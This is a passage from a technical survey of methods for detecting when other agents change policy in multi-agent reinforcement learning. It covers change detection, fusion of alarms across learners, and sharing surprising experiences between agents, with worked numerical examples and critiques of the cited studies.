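where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the detector is. When the total for the assumed policy reaches the threshold, OPS-DeMo raises an alarm and turns to the policy with the smallest total. It halves the new policy's total so that it doesn't switch again at once.

Suppose robot 1 assumes that robot 2 takes A 95% of the time, with α = 0.9 and a threshold of 5. Then e₁ is 0.095, e₂ is 0.5 and d is about 0.135. A trip to B adds about 0.81 to the total and a trip to A subtracts about 0.09, so the effect of one stray trip to B disappears after ten normal rounds. If robot 2 switches to always taking B, the alarm comes after seven rounds. At α = 0.99, the effect of a stray trip takes 18 normal rounds to disappear. Robot 2 makes a stray trip about every 20 rounds even when its policy hasn't changed, so the errors can accumulate and cause a false alarm.

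Like CUSUM, the method adds up evidence from zero, but its error measure loses some information. If robot 1's model gives A and B equal probability, every action has an error of 0.5 and the decay is also 0.5, so the total stays at zero whatever robot 2 does. CUSUM would detect a switch from equal probabilities to 90% A in about 25 rounds if set to allow one false alarm in 10,000. Mridul and colleagues list policies with uniform action probabilities as a problem for future work.

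Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a 10 × 10 grid where two predators had to catch two prey within 40 steps. One predator changed its target every 100 steps, and the second had to work out which prey its partner was chasing and go after the other one. The second predator's average reward per episode was 90.0 with OPS-DeMo and 60.1 with ordinary PPO, with standard deviations of 18.8 and 53.0. This advantage doesn't come from detection alone, because OPS-DeMo also had models of both of its partner's policies and a response trained for each, while the PPO agent chose its actions from the current state alone. They did not test BPR+ or SAM, so the results don't show which detector works best.

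### Teammates of known types

Ad hoc teamwork studies agents that must cooperate with partners they have not trained with, as a footballer does when joining a team of strangers. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) explains that many such agents have a list of teammate types, each with its own rule for choosing actions. The agent infers a teammate's type from its behaviour, usually with Bayes' rule, and usually assumes that the type never changes.

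Mirsky and colleagues describe two ways to drop this assumption when the possible types are known. The first, ConvCPD, arranges the likelihoods of the types over time like an image, with types on one axis and time on the other. It then uses a neural network of the kind used to recognise pictures to look for the pattern of a switch. The second method lets beliefs decay towards their starting values, which has much the same effect as the floor in BPR+.

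| Method | Evidence | Must the agent know the new policy beforehand? | How long must the other agent keep a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriftER | Right and wrong predictions | No | Long enough to learn a new model |
| BPR+ | Rewards | No, but it then responds much faster | A few rounds if known, otherwise the whole learning phase |
| OPS-DeMo | Observed actions | Yes | Long enough for errors to reach the threshold |
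| ConvCPD | Likelihood of each type over time | Yes | Long enough for the likelihoods to form a new pattern |

### Opponents that switch quickly

If a detector takes d rounds to recognise a switch and the other agent switches policy every N rounds, the agent responds to an outdated policy about d/N of the time. With a ten-round delay, that is 5% of the time if the other agent switches every 200 rounds and 50% if it switches every 20.

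Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, tested an agent in two simulated fruit-collecting games against an opponent that alternated between a cooperative and a selfish policy. The agent used a neural network to estimate from recent play how cooperative its opponent was, and then chose a slightly more cooperative policy for itself. The researchers varied the interval between switches from 50 to 200 episodes in one game and from 100 to 500 in the other. Detection was less accurate when the opponent switched more often. The agent needed several episodes to recognise a new policy, and by the time it had adjusted, the opponent might have changed again.

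Smoothing adds to the delay. In the game with the longer intervals, each new estimate had a weight of 0.02, so after a switch the agent's running estimate took about 34 updates to move halfway to the new value and about 114 to move 90% of the way. A larger weight would speed up the response but make the agent more sensitive to single misleading estimates.

### Prediction and payoff after a switch

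A quick and accurate prediction is useful only if it leads to a better action. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) measured prediction and action separately. One learner played against three opponents in 12 small games, some cooperative and some competitive. The opponents changed their behaviour every 200 rounds and had a 1% chance of changing in any other round. For the 100 rounds after each switch, the researchers totalled the payoff the learner lost compared with the best response to the opponent's true action probabilities. They scored its predictions over the same rounds by their extra Shannon surprise compared with a forecast that used the true probabilities.

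ESL describes opponents with three "prototypes", or typical patterns of behaviour. It updates its belief about each opponent after every observation and adjusts the prototypes after every second one. One rival method, a switch-aware filter, takes the possibility of a switch into account in every prediction but never adjusts its prototypes.

| Method | Payoff lost after switches |
|---|---|
| ESL | 163.0 |
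| Online EM, which also learns prototypes | 187.1 |
| Fixed prototypes | 203.6 |
| Fixed prototypes, switch-aware filter | 207.8 |

The switch-aware filter made the best predictions of the four methods but lost the most payoff. It lost 44.8 more than ESL (95% confidence interval 34.1 to 55.6), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the filter's fixed prototypes were random, and the opponents acted at random just after a switch and took 80 rounds to settle into their new behaviour. Both conditions may have favoured a method that adjusts its prototypes. A switch-aware filter that also learned its prototypes would be a stronger baseline, and Shukla and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

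They also prove that a model that predicts better can adapt worse, using an example with two opponent types. The learner's reward is 1 if its action matches the type and −1 otherwise. One action reveals the type and the other reveals nothing. A model that treats the types as identical can predict slightly better before a switch because it reserves no probability for the other type, but after the switch it cannot detect the change. With this model, a learner that tries the revealing action in about one round in ten loses about 180 over 101 rounds. With a model that separates the types, the expected loss is at most 36, because two revealing observations are enough to correct the learner's belief.

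Some policy changes don't require a new response. In another experiment, Shukla and colleagues changed the opponents' action probabilities by a controlled amount in 36 conditions. Moving 10% of the probability to other actions changed the learner's best response in only 5 conditions, while moving 30% changed it in 10 and moving 70% changed it in 26. An alarm after every 10% shift would therefore have correctly detected a change in the opponent's policy, but that change would usually have been irrelevant to the learner's choice.

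### Attribution

So far, we have assumed the learner knows that any change must come from the other agent. Now suppose a robot is waiting at a door that its partner normally opens from the far side, and the door stays shut. The door may be jammed, or the partner may have changed its policy and stopped opening it. The robot would need a repair or another route in the first case, and a new arrangement with its partner in the second.

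If the robot sees only the shut door, both explanations predict the same observations. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after waiting = odds before waiting × P(door shut | jammed) / P(door shut | partner has stopped)

Both probabilities are 1, so the odds never change. After a thousand rounds, the robot can be certain that something is wrong and still have learned nothing about the cause. No other statistic computed from the same observations can distinguish the two cases, because the observations are equally probable in both.

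The robot needs an observation that the two explanations predict differently. It could push the door itself. If a push opens a working door 90% of the time and never opens a jammed one, a single failed push multiplies the odds of a jam over the other explanation by ten. A camera on the far side or a message from the partner would also help.

The two robots in the building face the same problem when robot 1 sees only its own rewards and gets 0 in A. More trips to A can't show whether A has closed or robot 2 has moved to B, but one trip to B can, as long as robot 2 keeps doing what it was doing. Robot 1 gets 6 in B if robot 2 has moved there and 0 if robot 2 is still trying A. But if A has closed and both robots test B in the same round, each gets 6 and wrongly concludes that the other had already moved.

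Utimula, Hayaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Using reinforcement learning to autonomously identify sources of error for agents in group missions*, automated the search for a useful test. A central base directed three agents to carry items to goal posts. The base detected that one agent's recorded position didn't change in one direction. Either its motor had failed and it could not move that way, or its sensor had failed and did not register the movement.

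The base simulated both explanations and looked for the group movement that would make their predicted outcomes differ most. Nearly all movements made no difference, so gradient-based optimisation had no useful gradient, and the researchers used reinforcement learning instead. It found a plan in which another agent bumped into the faulty one. The collision would change the faulty agent's recorded position if its motor had failed, but not if its sensor had. The result indicated that the motor had failed, and the base then learned a new plan in which the other agents pushed the disabled one towards its goal.

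The study shows that agents can find a test without a programmed rule for it, but the base already had a list of two possible faults and an accurate simulation of each, and it controlled all three agents. A robot would find it harder to tell a jammed door from an uncooperative partner, because it can't direct the partner's part in the test and may not have a good model of how the partner will react.

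### A partner who keeps learning

All these detectors assume that the other agent keeps one policy for a while, then switches to another. A partner that learns continuously may have no such change point. Suppose robot 2 starts by taking A 95% of the time and lowers this probability by one percentage point a round. With the same settings as before (α = 0.9 and a threshold of 5), OPS-DeMo would raise an alarm at about round 38. Robot 2 would still be taking A 57% of the time, so A would remain robot 1's better choice, with an expected reward of 5.7 against 2.6 for B. B would become better only in round 58. If robot 1's bank contained only "95% A" and "95% B", both totals would be at the threshold when the alarm came, and neither model would describe robot 2.

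Robot 1 could instead keep updating its estimate of how often robot 2 takes A, and move to B when the estimate falls below 37.5%. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate would lag by about nine rounds on average. Its standard deviation would be about 11 percentage points, so robot 1 might move much too early or too late. This approach doesn't need a change point, but it assumes that robot 2's drift doesn't depend on what robot 1 does.

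That assumption often fails when both agents learn. Mirsky and colleagues note that most ad hoc teamwork methods are not designed for teammates who adapt, since the learner would have to consider how they respond to its own behaviour. Shukla and colleagues used opponents that switched policies regardless of how well the learner was doing, and did not test agents that learn together.

Testing whether another agent has changed its policy can itself cause a change. If A is open and robot 1 goes to B to check whether robot 2 is there, robot 2 gets 0 in A and lowers its estimate for that passage. One trip has little effect, but if robot 2 uses Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 and values A at 10 and B at 6, five test trips in a row will make it prefer B. On the next trip, robot 1 would find robot 2 in B and detect a policy switch that its own tests had caused.

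## Combining alarms from several learners

When each member of a team runs its own detector, the team needs a rule for how many alarms justify a response. If all the robots restart learning whenever any detector raises an alarm, one robot's unlucky run of rewards can disrupt the whole team. If they wait until every detector agrees, a robot that never goes near a newly closed passage can delay the whole team's response to the closure.

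Statisticians have studied how to combine alarms in sensor networks, where several sensors monitor for the same event and report to a central computer called the fusion centre. The fusion centre uses a fusion rule to turn these reports into one decision.

### Fusion rules for sensors

Each sensor runs its own CUSUM. There are three basic ways to combine the sensors' totals:

- The first-alarm rule acts as soon as any total reaches its threshold.
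- The all-together rule acts when every total is above its threshold at the same moment.
- The sum rule adds up the totals and acts when the sum reaches a threshold.

A fusion centre that receives the raw observations can instead add up the sensors' evidence at each step and run a single CUSUM on the result. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2014), in *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System*, use this pooled CUSUM as the standard of comparison. It assumes that the change reaches every sensor at once, that the sensors' observations are independent, and that the distributions before and after the change are known. Its delay is then approximately

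delay ≈ ln T / (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_K)

where T is the average time between false alarms and D₁ to D_K are the divergences at the K sensors. A rule is asymptotically optimal if the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as false alarms become ever rarer.

Yajun Mei proved in 2005 that the all-together rule is asymptotically optimal under the same assumptions, even though each sensor sends only a single bit. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Moustakides, 2012) points out that the first-alarm rule is not asymptotically optimal. That rule uses only one sensor's evidence.

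The first-alarm rule does better if the change can reach the sensors at different times and the aim is to detect the earliest change point. Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor (2008), in *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection*, prove that the rule is asymptotically optimal in this case if the sensors are independent. In the worst case the change has reached only one sensor, so the others provide no evidence of it. Watching N sensors instead of one adds at most ln N / D to the delay, because each sensor needs a higher threshold to keep the team's false alarms rare.

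*Quickest Detection over Sensor Networks with Unknown Post-Change Distribution* (Sargun and Koksal, 2020) cites a proof that the sum rule is asymptotically optimal no matter which sensors the change affects. But *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) reports that the rule works well only when the change affects many sensors.

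### Five detectors in numbers

Suppose five learners each monitor for a drop in success from 90% to 50%, and the team accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps. One detector needs about 9.21 / 0.51 = 18 steps to detect the drop. If all five learners experience the same drop and their observations are independent, they provide 5 · 0.51 = 2.55 nats of evidence per step, so the pooled CUSUM needs about 9.21 / 2.55 = 3.6 steps. The table applies the same approximation to the other rules.

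| Rule | Asymptotically optimal if | Threshold | Delay if all five change | Delay if only one changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled CUSUM | The change reaches every sensor at once | 9.2 | 3.6 | Usually no detection |
| All together | The change reaches every sensor at once | 1.8 for each total | 3.6 in theory, longer in practice | Usually no detection |
| First alarm | The aim is to detect the earliest of several change points | 10.8 for each total | About 12 | About 21 |
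| Sum | The change reaches any group of sensors at once | At most 19.5 | At most about 8 | At most about 38 |

The pooled CUSUM fails when only one of the five learners is affected, because the other four keep supplying evidence of no change. The affected learner adds an average of 0.51 per step and each of the others subtracts 0.37, so the pooled total falls by an average of 0.96 per step. The total tends to rise only when at least three learners are affected, and with exactly three, detection takes about 12 steps.

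The sum rule avoids this cancellation because each learner's total cannot fall below zero. But the unaffected learners' totals are sometimes positive by chance, so the sum needs a higher threshold. An argument from Liu and colleagues shows that 19.5 is high enough in this example, though a lower value might be enough. The increase in the threshold grows much more slowly than ln T, so it hardly matters when false alarms are extremely rare. At one false alarm in 10,000 steps, it can double the threshold, so the rule can be asymptotically optimal and still perform poorly in practice.

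Fellouris and Moustakides similarly warn that the all-together rule can do worse than simpler schemes, especially with many sensors. In the example, a learner whose total starts at zero has an 11 in 16 chance of being above its threshold four steps after the change. The chance that all five learners are above their thresholds at that point is only about 15%.

False alarms are the main problem with the first-alarm rule. If ten learners each raise one false alarm per 1,000 steps, independently, a team that acts on any alarm gets a false alarm about every 100 steps. To restore the rate of one per 1,000, each learner must raise its threshold by ln 10 (about 2.3), which adds about 4.5 steps to the delay. The problem is worse with slower detectors. PPR raised a false alarm about every 2,000 episodes, so ten learners with independent returns would raise one about every 200, which is shorter than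 PPR's detection delay of about 250 episodes.

### When the change affects only some of the team

Liu and colleagues improve the sum rule by shrinking or removing small totals before adding them. One version discards every total below a cutoff, a second subtracts the cutoff from each total and counts negative results as zero, and a third keeps only the few largest totals. If the five totals are 7.0, 1.5, 0.6, 0 and 0, their plain sum is 9.1. Subtracting a cutoff of 2 from each leaves 5.0, all from the learner that probably met the change. An unaffected learner's total is below 2 at least 86% of the time, so it usually adds nothing to the sum, and the team can use a lower alarm threshold.

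A team may also want to ignore changes that affect only a few members. Xie and colleagues describe a rule that detects when at least η of N sensors have changed by adding up only the N − η + 1 smallest totals. With five sensors and η = 3, it adds the three smallest. If two sensors have changed, the three smallest totals can all come from unaffected sensors, so their sum stays low. Once three have changed, at least one of the three smallest totals must come from an affected sensor, so the sum keeps rising. A rule like this could suit five robots that share a convention, since they might have no reason to abandon it when one robot's door sticks.

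Similar rules protect against a faulty or hostile sensor. If an attacker may control one sensor, the fusion centre can wait until two totals have crossed their thresholds.

### Voting on alarms: RBO-Coop-UCB

Learning agents often have no fusion centre, but they may be able to communicate with neighbours. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Cheng and Maghsudi, 2023) presents a voting method for this case called RBO-Coop-UCB. The agents face a multi-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. All agents have the same options, and the payoff probabilities change abruptly at unknown times.

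The agents form a network, and each sees its own choices and rewards and those of its neighbours. An agent usually picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as observations accumulate. Agents with more neighbours than those around them get a larger bonus, because more teammates benefit from what they discover. Each agent also tries every option at regular intervals so that its detectors keep receiving data.

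For each option, the agent runs a version of Bayesian online detection on its own and its neighbours' rewards. The detector raises an alarm when a run that began after the last restart becomes more probable than one that began at the restart. After an alarm, the agent discards its data only if enough neighbours have also raised an alarm about the same option within a recent window. The window is about as long as the detector's expected delay, so that alarms from faster and slower detectors can count together.

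Suppose an agent has four neighbours, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in the relevant period. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least two is about 0.06%. Cheng and Maghsudi say the vote needs more than half of the neighbours, but half is enough in their formula. With two neighbours, a single alarm would then be enough, and the chance of a false restart would rise to about 2%. Cheng and Maghsudi also assume that neighbours' false alarms are independent, although neighbouring detectors process some of the same rewards. If all four detectors in the first example had identical data, they would raise false alarms together, and the risk would stay at 1% despite the vote.

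The method's theoretical guarantee concerns regret, the expected reward the agents lose by not always choosing the best option. For K agents, M options, N periods between changes and T rounds, the regret of the whole group is at most a constant times

K · N · M · log T + K · √(M · T · log T)

The first term covers relearning in each period, and the second mostly reflects the regular trials of every option. With five options and 10,000 rounds, the recommended share of such trials is about 6.8%, or 680 rounds per agent. The group bound is K times the bound for one agent, so it doesn't prove that agents gain by sharing.

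The evidence for a gain comes from experiments by Cheng and Maghsudi, who used artificial data with three agents, click records from Yahoo's front page with five, and digital marketing data with seven. They tested the Bayesian detector and a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) detector, each with and without cooperation. The table gives totals over ten runs.

| Data | Detector | Changes detected, alone → cooperating | Delay in steps, alone → cooperating | False-alarm rate, alone → cooperating |
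|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Bayesian | 108 → 93 of 120 | 106.7 → 63.1 | 0.024% → 0.002% |
| Artificial | GLR | 60 → 60 of 120 | 99.3 → 98.8 | 0.0003% → 0 |
| Yahoo | Bayesian | 358 → 314 of 400 | 257.2 → 234.8 | 0.004% → 0.001% |
| Yahoo | GLR | 77 → 92 of 400 | 730.3 → 787.2 | 0.006% → 0.005% |
| Marketing | Bayesian | 556 → 481 of 770 | 105.1 → 79.0 | 0.010% → 0.003% |
| Marketing | GLR | 144 → 178 of 770 | 194.2 → 242.2 | 0.011% → 0.009% |

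Cooperation greatly reduced false alarms from the Bayesian detector and shortened its delay, but it also made the agents miss more changes. For this detector, Cheng and Maghsudi's own counts therefore contradict their conclusion that cooperation improves the chances of correct detection. The delay may be shorter partly because the agents missed the changes that were slowest to detect. With the GLR detector, cooperating agents detected more changes on the Yahoo and marketing data but took longer to do so.

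These comparisons don't isolate the effect of voting, because cooperating agents also shared their rewards. The counts for the artificial data are also hard to interpret. The paper describes three changes, so three agents over ten runs could make at most 90 correct detections, but it reports 93 and 108.

RBO-Coop-UCB had the lowest regret of the change-detecting methods on the artificial data and the lowest of all the methods on the marketing data. On the Yahoo data it did about as well as the cooperating GLR version, even though it detected over three times as many changes. Cheng and Maghsudi explain that four of those changes left the best option the same, so restarting after them only reduced the agents' reward.

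*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) distinguishes two ways a single agent can respond to this problem. The agent can restart after any option changes, or only when the best option may have changed. If detection has gone correctly so far, the algorithm in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) finds the next change within a set delay with probability at least 1 − 1/T, where T is the number of rounds.

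### From sensors to learners

The optimality proofs for fusion rules assume that an alarm can't affect what the sensors observe. Fellouris and Moustakides explicitly exclude communication between sensors and feedback from the fusion centre. The agents in RBO-Coop-UCB do act on alarms, but an option's payoff doesn't depend on who else chooses it. Neither the fusion-rule proofs nor those for RBO-Coop-UCB cover two robots that earn a reward only when they choose the same passage. The calculations below use that example to suggest what could go wrong, but they are not general results.

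#### Shared rewards

Teammates often receive the same reward, so their evidence isn't independent. Suppose five learners observe the same successes and failures in a passage, and the team adds up their evidence as if they had observed them separately. Every failure then counts five times. A second failure within three steps of the first crosses the threshold of 9.21, which would cause a false alarm about every 47 steps while the passage still worked normally. The team had intended to allow one false alarm in 10,000. Voting wouldn't prevent these false alarms, because five identical detectors always agree.

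Hadjiliadis and colleagues leave correlated sensors as a possible extension of their work. Liu and colleagues suggest modelling how the data streams normally vary together, then monitoring what the model fails to predict. For example, a team could monitor the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it expects given its joint action. This would remove variation that the joint action explains, but if five learners all had the same remaining error, they would still provide only one piece of evidence.

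#### Different places

Learners also gather evidence at different rates because they visit different places. If one of the five uses the passage every round and each of the others uses it once every 20 rounds, together they gather 0.51 · (1 + 4/20) = 0.61 nats per round. Even with perfect pooling, the delay is about 15 rounds, compared with 3.6 if all five used the passage every round.

Reduced sampling does little harm if sensors adjust it to the evidence. Banerjee and Veeravalli let sensors skip observations to save power when recent data suggest that nothing has changed, but require them to observe at every step once the evidence starts to favour a change. They prove that sensors can skip any fixed fraction of observations before the change while the all-together rule remains asymptotically optimal.

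A reward-seeking learner tends to leave a failing option before it has seen enough failures to trigger its alarm. At a step size of 0.1, the Q-learning robot leaves A after five zero rewards in a row, but its CUSUM alarm would trigger only after six.

#### Unknown distributions

A learner rarely knows what rewards to expect after a change. Sargun and Koksal use a two-stage test to handle the same problem in sensors. Each sensor computes a statistic that should rise after a change, such as the variance of its readings, and the fusion centre runs one CUSUM on the sum of these statistics. When the CUSUM crosses its threshold, the fusion centre compares the recent readings with the pattern that a false alarm would most probably produce. If the two are too similar, it cancels the alarm and starts again.

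The test's detection delay is provably within a constant factor of the best possible, even if the affected sensors are also unknown. But the test needs the exact distribution of each sensor's readings before the change, which a team that is still learning can't supply.

#### Chains of alarms

The most important difference is that one learner's response to an alarm can trigger alarms in its teammates. Suppose both robots use passage A and are rewarded in 90% of rounds. Robot 1's detector raises a false alarm, so robot 1 discards its estimates and chooses at random while it relearns. Robot 2 stays in A but is now rewarded in only 45% of rounds, because robot 1 is there half the time. Robot 2's CUSUM rises by about 0.62 per round and reaches its threshold after roughly 15 rounds.

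Robot 2 has correctly detected a change, but the passage is the same as before. If robot 2 takes the alarm to mean that the environment changed and starts exploring too, robot 1 has to relearn alongside a partner that is also choosing actions at random.

A voting rule could wrongly count this chain as confirmation. The second alarm comes 15 rounds after the first, so a voting window as long as one detector's normal delay, about 18 rounds, would include both. Voting filters out false alarms that occur independently, but here the first false alarm caused the second. A longer window would include even more of these secondary alarms.

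In a large team, if each alarm causes an average of m further alarms and m is below 1, one false alarm leads to an average of 1 / (1 − m) alarms in total, including itself. This gives 2 alarms for m = 0.5 and 10 for m = 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the alarms can continue for as long as there are learners left to react. Researchers could estimate m by restarting one agent in a trained team when nothing has changed, then comparing the number of alarms its teammates raise with the number in matched runs without the restart.

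Robot 2 could avoid mistaking robot 1's absence for a deteriorated passage if it saw where robot 1 went. The reward is always 0 when the robots split up, whatever the state of the passage, so robot 2's detector should count only rounds in which both robots used the passage. If robot 2 can't observe robot 1's choice, robot 1 would have to send it.

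## Messages about surprise between learners

If robot 1 raises a yes-or-no alarm, robot 2 learns that something may have changed, but not where or how. A more detailed message can provide that information. Suppose passage A has always given a reward of 10, and after some round robot 1 sends its choice and reward, "A, 0". Robot 2 knows which passage it took itself, so it can tell whether A has closed or the robots chose different passages.

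An agent can also learn about a change from a teammate's message instead of encountering it directly. In the taxi example of Keren and colleagues, a taxi that fails to get through a familiar street broadcasts the failed attempt, including the place, the action and the result. A taxi across the city can then avoid that street and keep everything else it has learned. If the message said only that something unexpected had happened, the second taxi would have to choose between ignoring the warning and doubting everything it had learned about the city.

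### Misaligned experiences

To avoid overloading the channel, the taxis broadcast only their most surprising experiences. Keren and colleagues select these by "misalignment", the gap between the received reward r and the expected reward r̂, divided by the received reward:

J = |r − r̂| / r, with r̂ ≈ Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the agent's policy would choose in the next state s′. The expected reward is the agent's estimated value before the step minus its estimated value afterwards. The measure therefore responds to a blocked road even though the immediate reward is the same as usual. Suppose a taxi receives a reward of −1 for each step, and its value estimates are 49 for its present position and 50 for the next cell. If it moves as planned, r̂ is 49 − 50 = −1, which matches the reward. If the road is blocked, the taxi stays where it is and r̂ is 49 − 49 = 0, which differs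 from the reward by 1.

However, dividing by the reward causes problems. The blocked taxi's reward is −1, so its misalignment J is −1 as defined, lower than the 0 of an ordinary move. A taxi that broadcast the experiences with the highest J would never report the blocked road. Taking the absolute value of the denominator would fix this, and the researchers' code may already do this. When passage A closes, the robots' reward is 0 and J is undefined. Even when rewards are positive, J is larger for a fall in reward than for a similar rise. If the robots expect 10 from A, a fall to 1 gives J = 9, while a rise to 20 gives only 0.5.

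The 2025 version of the study, by Shraga and colleagues, adds a second measure, the absolute size of the value error, which does not have these problems. The measure is 10 for the closed passage.

Keren and colleagues use misalignment in three protocols. In the compulsory broadcast, every agent sends up to a fixed number of its most misaligned transitions at each step, and the others add them to their replay buffers. In the two learned protocols, each agent sends one initially meaningless symbol from a fixed set, and everyone sees all the symbols at the next step. The self-centred protocol trains an agent to choose the symbol that would have minimised its own misalignment one step earlier. The group-centred protocol trains agents to minimise the team's total misalignment. These agents also see their teammates' misaligned observations and learn to predict the others' average misalignment.

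A symbol can affect a teammate's next action, but a broadcast transition has no effect until the teammate trains on it. If ten reports of a blocked road enter a buffer of a million transitions, about one in 390 random batches of 256 contains one of them. Replaying the transitions with the largest errors more often would help, because the new reports conflict with what the receiver has learned and so produce large errors.

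### Group resilience

To compare the protocols, Keren and colleagues define group resilience as the share of its earlier performance that a team keeps after a change of bounded size. Let U(M) be the team's total discounted reward in the original environment M. A team has resilience C_K if its expected reward over changed environments M′, none further than K from M, satisfies

E[U(M′)] ≥ C_K · U(M)

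In the experiments, C_K is the average reward after the change divided by the reward before it. Since the agents keep learning, this average mixes the initial loss with the speed of recovery. A team whose reward drops to 20% of its earlier level and stays there gets the same score as one whose reward drops to zero and returns to 40% halfway through the measurement.

The measure can also favour a mediocre team, as Shraga and colleagues warn. Two robots that always take B earn 6 before and after A closes, so their resilience is 1. Two robots that take A and switch to B in the round A closes have a resilience of 0.6, although they earn more before the closure and the same afterwards. The researchers also give a stricter definition that compares each reward with the best one achievable in that environment, and under it both pairs would reach the maximum of 1. But the best achievable reward is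 often unknown, and the experiments use the simpler ratio.

The researchers tested the protocols in three environments, with eight runs each. In Cleanup, seven agents harvest apples, which grow only if some agents stop harvesting to clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain, so greedy agents can strip the field. In Multi-Taxi, two or three taxis carry passengers around a small grid. After some training, the researchers added walls, changed starting positions or moved rewards until the change reached a set size. They also tested "social influence", an earlier method by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in which agents choose the messages that most affect what their teammates do next, regardless of surprise.

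| Protocol | Cleanup, K = 50 | Cleanup, K = 200 | Harvest, K = 200 | Multi-Taxi, K = 200 | Reward in Cleanup before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 3.56 |
| Social influence | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 7.49 |
| Compulsory broadcast | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 4.47 |
| Self-centred symbols | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 4.81 |
| Group-centred symbols | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 11.41 |

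Every form of communication raised resilience, most of all in Cleanup under the largest change. There, group-centred messages raised resilience from 0.06 to 0.27 (standard deviations 0.05 and 0.08), so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The results give little reason to think that surprise itself helped, though. Social influence reached 0.25 in the same test, and the difference of 0.02 is less than half its standard error. Under the largest change, the three surprise protocols did better than social influence in two of nine comparisons (by 0.02 each time), tied in two and did worse in five. The evidence does support the broader claim that teams that communicate keep more of their performance after a change. Surprise may have helped more before the environment changed, when the group-centred team earned about 50% more than the social-influence team in Cleanup. But the group-centred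 agents also saw some of their teammates' observations, which alone could explain the advantage.

The earlier version of the study reports that all agents used A3C, an algorithm that normally learns from fresh experience and has no replay buffer. The later version reports that the taxis used DQN, which has one, but gives identical taxi results. It is therefore unclear which algorithm produced the taxi results in the table, and how the compulsory broadcast worked for agents without a buffer.

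Shraga and colleagues also tested five miners in the mine who shared the experiences with the largest value errors. These miners were more resilient than miners who didn't communicate. The test would need a third group that shared experiences picked at random to show whether surprise made the difference.

### Surprising experiences and random ones

That control exists for an unchanged environment. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, NeurIPS 2023) presented SUPER, the method the miners used. In the main version, each agent keeps a list of the value errors from its last 1,500 experiences and shares a new experience if its error is among the largest, for example the top 10%.

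In the game Pursuit, agents earn rewards only by cornering moving targets together. After 800,000 steps, agents that shared nothing had an average return of 181, while SUPER agents had 455. Sharing everything brought no significant gain. Neither did sharing a few experiences chosen at random, so selecting them by surprise mattered, at least in this game. The best results came from sharing between 1% and 10% of experiences.

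In *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL*, a preliminary study of an exploration method, agents learned best when they pooled all their experience in one buffer. Sharing only scores for how novel a situation was gave comparable performance at one setting and worse learning at others. These results favor sharing experiences over sharing scores alone, but they conflict with SUPER's finding that pooling everything is useless. The two studies used different games, so the best amount to share may depend on the task.

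SUPER could give teammates a burst of relevant experiences right after an abrupt change, when they need them, although Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not test such a change. It sets its sharing threshold from recent errors. If every experience after the change has a larger error than any before it, an agent that normally shares 10% of its experiences will share all of roughly its first 150 new ones before returning to its usual rate.

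Value errors also stay large for reasons unrelated to any change in the environment. Kota, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Novelty-Gated Experience Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents could have large errors in states they visited often, because their teammates' policies kept changing. Up to 30% of the experiences selected for their large errors were redundant by the researchers' measure. The researchers therefore selected only experiences with large errors in states the agent had rarely visited. This did not improve performance, and results varied more between runs. They suspect that the filter sometimes removed experiences the team needed for coordination.

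A more serious defect is that such a filter can block messages about unexpected changes in familiar places. The robots know Passage A best, so a filter based on visit counts would block the message that it has closed. It would also block a message about a change on the taxi's usual street.

### The Unexpectedness Encoding Scheme

A value error is a single number about rewards. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead let agents describe what they failed to predict. They object that an earlier version of misalignment depends on the immediate reward, which can be noisy and leaves out long-term value. Their Unexpectedness Encoding Scheme (UES) works in three steps:

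1. A neural network predicts the agent's next observation from its last observation, its action and the messages it had received.
2. The agent subtracts the actual observation from the prediction. Both are lists of 64 numbers, so the difference shows in which respects the prediction failed.
3. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the difference into a short message. It learns to do this by trying to reconstruct the original 64 numbers from the compressed ones.

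An unpredicted observation may be irrelevant to the task, so Lee and colleagues combine this message with a second one that the agent learns from its rewards. Each part of the combined message has five numbers, and the versions with only one kind of message use ten, so the total length is the same.

In the test, two robots in a simulated warehouse fetched requested shelves, took them to a goal and returned them. Each robot saw only its own tile and the eight around it. Three obstacles moved every 1,000 steps during training, so the robots were used to some change. After ten million steps, Lee and colleagues moved the robots to one of two new warehouses. One had extra goals, and the other had its shelves pushed towards the walls, where other shelves blocked the way. The robots then learned for ten more batches of episodes. The table gives shelves delivered per episode, averaged over five runs.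 The percentages are shares of each method's training performance, which Lee and colleagues do not report.

| Method | Training | Extra goals | Shelves moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 2.16 | 2.04 (94%) | 1.34 (62%) |
| Reward messages | 2.12 | 2.04 (96%) | 1.33 (63%) |
| Surprise messages | 2.21 | 2.04 (92%) | 1.25 (57%) |
| Both kinds combined | 2.51 | 2.29 (91%) | 1.45 (58%) |
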